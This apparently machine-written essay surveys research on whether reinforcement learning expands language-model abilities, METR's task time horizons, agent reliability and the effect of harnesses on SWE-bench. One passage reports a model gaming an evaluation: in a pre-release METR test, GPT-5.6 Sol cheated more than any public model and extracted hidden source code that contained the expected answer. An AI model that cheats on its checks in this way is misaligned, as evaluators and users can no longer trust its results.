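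Sun and colleagues provide the clearest case of a new ability. They invented a programming language for puzzles from an old online game about sorting robots, so the language could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of their 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because every reward was zero. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed until the model occasionally produced complete solutions, and switched back to rewarding only those. For about 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate suddenly climbed, and it eventually solved the whole set. However, the puzzles were all of one narrow type, and in related experiments trained models still did badly on problems that needed a quite different strategy.

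Other methods can also get past the zero-reward barrier. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, did so on a graph-search task by adding easier examples to the training problems. Cai and colleagues gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability before each of three rounds of training. Across five models, 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, although 38 others stopped being solvable. Because the worked solutions came from a teacher, reinforcement learning can't account for all of the gain.

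Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" ability rather than expanding it, because a 14-billion-parameter model's score at 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger test in which models wrote formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The starting model had already learned from examples, so this was not a comparison with a base model.

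| Experiment | Attempts | Change in share solved after training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why*, 30 problems | 64 | −3.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning | 256 | −0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME | 256 | −0.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, with worked solutions | 256 | +9.8 |
| *AuXSpec*, program specifications | 256 | +10.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, new puzzle language | 128 | +100 |

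### Why the experiments disagree

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that many of these results are compatible. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models on millions of text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and the player has to give up on the key and use a hammer. The researchers controlled how rare this switch was in the base model by setting how often it appeared in the training games.

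When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning nearly always taught a model to make it everywhere or not at all. The outcome could be predicted by estimating in advance how many groups of attempts would contain a success with the hammer. With about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of learning the switch. When the training games showed the switch in only one of 232 relevant decisions, none of the standard runs learned it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did. An experimenter who had stopped at the standard length would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not add the ability.

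These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, but larger models provide similar evidence. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to handle some kinds of physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. It learned all 10 kinds that it had got right more than 10% of the time before training, but only 6 of the 32 kinds that it had got right less than 0.5% of the time.

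Reinforcement learning may also build new abilities out of old ones, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem about 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the full solution is new in practice, so on long tasks bringing out existing abilities can also add a new one.

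### Tuning the car, and what it costs

The results of Yue and colleagues fit Newport's car metaphor, in which the power comes from pretraining. They fit less well with Newport's expectation of only incremental improvement, since reinforcement learning more than doubled the model's score on hard problems when it had one attempt at each. The puzzle experiment of Sun and colleagues doesn't fit the metaphor at all.

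The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that further gains from reinforcement learning would soon require large increases in total training computation. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation when answering, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning began at around 1% of the computation used for pretraining, so a tenfold increase added only 9% to the total. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

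Ord also argued that most of the early improvement came from longer reasoning, which the training had made useful. Responses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment doubled in length after training, which is consistent with this. The cost estimate is less certain because it is based on a few charts and assumes that methods stay about as efficient. Liu and colleagues changed how they used computation and got further gains from a model that had stopped improving.

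New mathematics is a harder test for both arguments. If a reasoning model proves a new result and a computer confirms the proof, that is strong evidence against a forecast of merely incremental gains. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of post-training, because the system may also have had a better base model, a better harness and a very large number of attempts. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give the base model the same harness and budget. The proof would not refute Ord either, since the company may have paid the higher price.

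### What one attempt is worth

Someone who hands a model a task usually gets one answer. For problem A in the example above, that answer is right one time in five before training and four times in five afterwards. The base model's perfect score when allowed 100 attempts is little use to a person who can't tell which answers are right. Training can therefore change which tasks it is sensible to hand over, even if it adds no ability in the narrow sense.

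The difference compounds over several steps, as it did for Auto-GPT. The base model would solve five problems like A in a row about once in 3,000 tries, and the trained model about once in three. Training also reduces the work of checking answers. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches documents to answer questions. After reinforcement learning, the best of two attempts beat the best of 16 by the original model, so a person choosing between answers would have far fewer to read.

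Being able to make many attempts matters to people who can check answers easily and reliably. A harness can run a program's tests and have the model try again until they pass, and a mathematician with a proof checker can let a model fail thousands of times. For these users, a model that has become more dependable on some problems but almost never solves others it used to solve may be the worse choice.

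## GPT-2 to the models of 2026 on one measure of task length

Exam scores give little idea of how large a job a model can be given, and they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measured ability in units of working time. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) compared models going back to GPT-2 on this scale.

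The resulting series is the main evidence that models are given more responsibility because they have become more able. User trust doesn't affect the measurements, because METR gives each model the whole task and lets it work unsupervised until it finishes or runs out of time, whether or not anyone would do so in practice.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures how long each one takes people by paying professionals to attempt it. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each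 model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance that the model succeeds is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *h* and *β* are the values that best fit the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which (*t*/*h*)ᵝ equals one quarter.

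*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first results for GPT-5 as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a gentle slope, with a *β* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 20% chance of completing a task that takes a person about twelve and a half hours.

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, and the horizon doesn't measure how long users leave them running. METR also warns that its professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time.

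### From two seconds to a working week

METR has revised its estimates twice. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows the original and revised estimates, but the revised figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 predate the March correction.

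| Model | Year | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
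| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | about a working week |

Claude Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable when made with its January tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November with much longer tasks. The entry for GPT-6 Astra is from that update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

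The horizon grew about 4,800-fold between GPT-3 and Claude Opus 4.6, in under six years. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, but growth was faster towards the end. Using the January tasks, METR found that it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

The pace surprised even people who follow it professionally. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. By early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she already considered that forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

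### Two leaps compared

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On METR's original estimates, GPT-4 had 36 times the horizon of GPT-3, and GPT-5 had 25 times the horizon of GPT-4. If returns had diminished sharply after GPT-4, as Newport argued, the second step should have been much smaller than the first.

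The revised estimates support Newport's account even less. They lower GPT-4's horizon and raise GPT-5's, so the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 becomes a factor of about 60. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would shrink to a factor of about 23, although that figure combines old tasks for GPT-3 with new ones for GPT-4. Both increases are large on either set of tasks, but which one is larger depends on the tasks METR included.

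Epoch AI also looked at ordinary benchmarks, but it could not use them to compare all three models directly. Before GPT-5 came out, other models had nearly solved most of the tests on which GPT-3 scored more than a trivial amount. OpenAI's o3 got 93% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its o4-mini got 99% on the programming test HumanEval. Epoch AI therefore used different benchmarks for each step, choosing well-known ones on which the earlier model had scored poorly. It found dramatic gains both times, but this method makes large gains likely, since a test the earlier model failed leaves the most room for improvement. The comparison of horizons is more informative because METR can add longer tasks as models improve.

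### Small gains per step

Rearranging McAteer's formula for Auto-GPT shows how small gains per step could produce such long horizons. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, setting *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the longest task, in steps, that it completes half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the length at a stricter standard. The table shows the results, rounded to whole steps.

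| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step multiplies the length by ten. On this account, METR's seven-month doubling time only requires models to halve their error rate per step every seven months. This fits METR's observation that agents seemed to struggle less with single steps than with stringing many of them together.

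The table also shows that the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate a user requires. At every level of ability, the 50% length is 69 times the 99% length. Suppose a company wants to check an agent's work often enough that each unchecked stretch has a 99% chance of being right. It has to check after every step if the model gets 99% of steps right, but only after every ten steps if the model gets 99.9% right. Users who tolerate more errors see the same tenfold improvement, but demanding users start from a much shorter length and may wait years before the model is of any use to them.

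### Where the assumption of independence fails

The formula ignores an agent's ability to repair its mistakes. It also assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that one step's outcome doesn't affect the others. These assumptions can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because errors cluster. A model that misreads the goal at the start will take many wrong steps, and a model that lacks knowledge it needs will fail however often it tries.

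METR's data on GPT-5 show this clustering. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at each task had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance on the mixed third, the figure is about 63%, so trying again helps less than the formula implies.

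A user who learns which third of the tasks the model reliably completes can hand those over with confidence, even though the model succeeds on only 50% of tasks of that length. People who stress familiarity have this sort of effect in mind, though familiarity can't help with the third that the model always fails.

Clustering may also explain part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Under the step formula, the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's is around a tenth. Part of this shortfall comes from the fitted curve, which is sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. To test its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The fitted curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled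 to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

Someone who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time should expect a much shorter horizon than the headline 50% figure. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a stricter standard delays when a model becomes good enough but doesn't remove the trend. If GPT-4's curve had the same slope as GPT-5's, GPT-4 would have completed a 25-minute task about 22% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

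METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred were impossible, even a perfect model would score below 99%. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, while the step formula would give two minutes. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements, but they are far below two hours.

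### How wrong the estimates could be

METR's estimates are least certain for the best models because it has few long tasks. None of the 228 January tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR timed people on only five. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Reasonable changes to the analysis also affect the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Fitting other curve shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also rough, since METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

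These errors matter much more for comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with a close rival than for judging whether ability grew. Even at the bottom of its confidence interval, Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 2,000 times GPT-3's horizon. The trend is also steadier than the individual estimates. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves and the ratios between models stay the same. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger professionals for harder tasks, which would alter the trend.

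A deeper problem is that equal proportional increases in task length may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

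GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the flat stretch that Fithian found, and GPT-5's was well beyond the top, so some of the 25-fold increase in Epoch AI's comparison may have needed little extra ability. This doesn't apply to the growth from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which took place at lengths where longer tasks are clearly harder.

Newer models also make task length harder to measure because they cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts. Users have a similar problem, since a result that passes every check is worth little if the agent cheated to pass.

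### What the series can separate

METR tests models after post-training, so the series cannot settle the dispute over raw ability in the narrow sense. But the early rise from two seconds to nine fairly clearly came from pretraining, because GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models. Later increases came from both better base models and more post-training.

There is some evidence that post-training accounts for much of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI separately found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Someone who counts post-training as elicitation could accept every number in METR's table and still argue that base models improved much less. METR's measurements involved no users, so it would be harder to argue that only users' trust had changed.

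The harness also varied, but changing it alone had modest effects. When METR moved its tests to new software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, o3's fell from 94 to 78, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6. Random variation could account for some of this. All of the changes were much smaller than the difference between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

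This comparison was between two modern harnesses. METR also chooses a harness to suit each model, from options that include commercial products such as Claude Code, so the harness was only roughly constant across the series. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because its tool-calling harness would have needed significant changes to work with them. That incompatibility is weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked more than the software of 2026.

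### Tidy tasks and real work

METR needs tasks that a newcomer can understand from written instructions and that a program can score. Most paid work is messier because it depends on earlier conversations and other people, and it may take months to find out whether it succeeded. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on its messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of its tasks.

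The gap is also large in companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated models' METR horizons at 80% success from their general benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found for research tasks set by its own staff, and 41 times the equivalent at Google.

A gap of that size need not contradict METR, which expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, with different horizon lengths. A more serious challenge is Naam's second finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The finding covers only four months at one company, but if that slower growth continued, the gap would keep widening and METR's series would be a poor guide to when people could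 hand over real projects.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

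Epoch AI ran a similar test with work from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the organisation's standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

Given the objection about tidy tasks, METR's series can help explain why people give models well-specified programming tasks that used to take a day, but it is weak evidence that a model can choose a research direction or run a department.

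### Accuracy and consistency

A model's average success rate can rise while its behaviour remains hard to predict. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested whether reliability had kept up with accuracy. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from an airline's simulated customers. The team used only 26 of the τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

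The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions to measure consistency. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)², so five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They combined consistency, robustness to changes and how well confidence predicts success into an overall reliability score.

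Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Models often solved a task on some attempts but not others, and rewording a request still changed many models' results. However, agents coped well when tools failed, newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules. On GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at telling which of their own answers were wrong. This matters for delegation because an agent that could identify its likely failures could send just those to a person.

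The consistency score measures whether a model gets the same result each time, so five failures out of five score 1, just as five successes do. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the lack of progress in consistency may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. This would also help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, though the researchers themselves suggest that larger models vary because they know more ways to solve a problem.

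So the study does not contradict METR's finding that the 80% horizon grew as quickly as the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizon is an average over many tasks, and very different agents can have the same average. One agent might always complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of completing each task. A user can soon learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

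Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark in only one harness, so a better harness might have made the same models more dependable. They also explain that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer could review the output before it took effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful with such review and unacceptable without it.

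## Coding agents: changing the model and the harness separately

METR's series compared models as they improved, using roughly constant harnesses. Programming also allows the opposite comparison, because dozens of teams have tested the same models in different harnesses on one benchmark, SWE-bench. Users' trust again doesn't affect the scores, so any difference comes from the model, the harness or how a team ran the test.

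### Real bug reports and hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (2023) took 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

To count as working, the patch has to pass every one of a set of tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, while others pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If the shop's billing bug were a SWE-bench problem, one test might bill three items and check that all three appear on the invoice, and others might check that tax and discounts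 were still correct.

Claude 2, the best model tested in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Most later results come from two smaller sets: SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 self-contained problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after software engineers checked 1,699 problems for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

### What a harness added to GPT-4

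In early systems, a search program picked the files whose words best matched the issue and pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote a patch in one attempt without running anything. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) replaced this retrieval method with a harness that lets the model work over multiple turns.

In each turn, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. The model might start by searching for a function that the issue mentions. The harness lists the matches, but if there are more than 50, it returns an instruction to narrow the search instead. When the model opens a file, the harness shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. The model can then replace, say, lines 404 to 407. If the new code has a syntax error, the harness discards the edit and returns an error message. To save space, the harness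 shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each. A run ends when the model submits its patch or has used $4 of computation.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with only a standard Linux shell, the command line that programmers use. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

| Setup | GPT-4 Turbo, full set | GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | Claude 3 Opus, full set | Claude 3 Opus, Lite |
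|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Linux shell | – | 11.0 | – | – |
| SWE-agent | 12.5 | 18.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score on the full set rose almost tenfold with no change to its weights, which is strong evidence that a harness can bring out ability that doesn't show in a simpler setup. On Lite, more than half the gain came from letting the model run commands in an ordinary shell and see the results. SWE-agent's purpose-built commands added the remaining seven points.

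Adding a tool could also make an agent perform worse. With a search tool that displayed matches one at a time, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.0% of the Lite issues, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. The model tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget.

The ranking of the two models also depended on the setup. Claude 3 Opus did better with retrieval, while GPT-4 Turbo did better in SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed around that model. The harness multiplied the scores of these two strong models, but the researchers also tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder and found both too weak to use as agents. Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, too few for many turns of work.

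### Seven harnesses and six models

By 2026 there were enough results to compare many pairs. The table uses percentage scores on SWE-bench Verified that Guo, Hao and colleagues collected from public sources for *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
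| SWE-agent | 23.2 | 33.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Agentless | 38.8 | 50.8 | – | – | – | – |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.4 | 51.8 | – | – | – | – |
| PatchPilot | – | 53.6 | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-agent with added tools | – | 49.0 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 73.2 | – |
| OpenHands | – | 53.0 | – | 70.4 | – | 77.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | – | – | 52.8 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 76.8 |

Reading along a row shows the effect of the model. In SWE-agent with added tools, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score by 24 points. Reading down a column shows the effect of the harness, which was up to 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues report a range of 73.2% to 77.6% for open-source harnesses, but this combines results from Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4's score varied by 5.6 points between two harnesses, and Opus 4.5's by 0.8.

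The 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar problem. The 33.6% run is dated June 2024, while the survey's other results for this model, where a version is specified, come from an update released that October. Without the June run, the scores range only from 49.0% to 53.6%.

These figures don't reliably show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness. The score rose 39.6 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original SWE-agent to Opus 4 in the version with added tools. If the harness changes first, it accounts for 15.4 of those points, or 39%, and the model accounts for the remaining 61%. The split might be quite different if the model changed first, but calculating it would require a score for Opus 4 in the original SWE-agent, which the survey doesn't have. The 39% also includes any gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October update.

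The bottom row supports a firmer conclusion, that a better model can more than make up for a simpler harness. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a shell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below that in every harness, including several that prescribe much more of the work. Agentless, for instance, always takes the model through the same stages of locating the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. The result fits Noam Brown's account of engineers whose elaborate systems around GPT-4o became unnecessary when better models arrived.

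### Why separate submissions are weak evidence

Most of these scores come from teams that tested their own systems. A team chooses its model and harness together, and a team with more money or skill may have the better version of both. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) adds that prompts, spending caps and limits on the number of turns also affect scores. In a controlled experiment, one group would run every model in every harness with the same limits, so that researchers could compare runs that differed only in the model or only in the harness.

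Even submissions that name the same harness and model can score very differently. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that three submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all pairing a harness from the company EPAM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 issues. EPAM had presumably changed the harness between submissions without renaming it. The best harness also depended on the model. EPAM's agent scored higher than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lower with GPT-4o, so applying a fixed correction for each harness can't turn such scores into a ranking of models.

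In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) tried to separate the factors statistically. The method treats a system's ability as the sum of a part due to the model, a part due to the harness and a part specific to their combination, and estimates how much each contributes to the variation among systems.

| Results used | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
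| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, so we cannot tell whether a strong result for one of them comes from the model or the harness. The second row uses only models and harnesses that overlap, but there are just ten of each, so the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line, has much more overlap and gives a more precise estimate of 4% to 14%.

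Bulut warns that none of these effects is causal. The shares also depend on which systems people submitted. If every team had used nearly the same model, the harness would account for most of the variation, even if the harnesses themselves were unchanged. So the 88% describes a leaderboard with very unequal models, and it doesn't mean a model would keep 88% of its ability without a harness.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on harder problems. Each combination of model and harness had the same 642 tasks and 50 minutes per task. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied by 7.5 points, from 84.1% to 91.6%. The harness affected token use more than scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

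This is better evidence than the survey's table, but it covers a narrow range. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95% with every harness, so a better harness could have added at most five points. All three harnesses were also modern and competent. The experiment suggests that the choice among good harnesses matters little for strong models, while SWE-agent's results show that a model can do much worse without a good harness.

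A good harness can still make up for a modest difference between models. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 52.7% of tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro in the paper's own harness, compared with 45.8% in an earlier research harness. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% in Anthropic's harness. Sonnet's lead is about five tasks out of 731, and the two companies ran their tests separately, so it is safest to treat the two scores as about equal.

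### Five harnesses for GPT-4o

Average scores can hide that different harnesses solve different problems. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source harnesses, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best harness resolved 147 issues, and the others each resolved between 102 and 119. Of the 184 issues that at least one harness resolved, only 52 were resolved by all five.

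Hao and colleagues conclude that the harness causes much of what looks like a model's limit. With the best harness, GPT-4o failed to resolve 37 issues that it resolved with at least one of the others, so it could do more than that harness's score showed.

But chance could produce some of the same pattern. If GPT-4o had a 40% chance of resolving a certain issue in each of five equally good harnesses, at least one would resolve it 92% of the time, but all five would do so only 1% of the time. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times, the issues it resolved varied considerably between runs, though its average score barely changed. Hao and colleagues' comparison lacks a fair baseline for the 184, which would be five runs of the best harness. Chance is less likely to explain the best harness's lead of at least 28 issues over each of the others.

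The total of 184 also overstates what a user could get, because only SWE-bench's hidden tests show which of five patches is right, and a user wouldn't have those tests.

### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

Anthropic and OpenAI build their harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, around their own models, so people often assume that other harnesses understate what those models can do. METR tested this in February 2026 by measuring time horizons.

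For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, METR compared Codex with Triframe, a harness METR built itself. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

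METR then used bootstrap samples to check whether the differences could be due to chance. For each sample, METR redrew the results at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favours Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements from the companies' harnesses either.

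METR looked for faults that might have lowered the products' scores. It read the records of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own harnesses, and rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also suspected that Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens allowed, but a run with 32 million barely changed the horizon.

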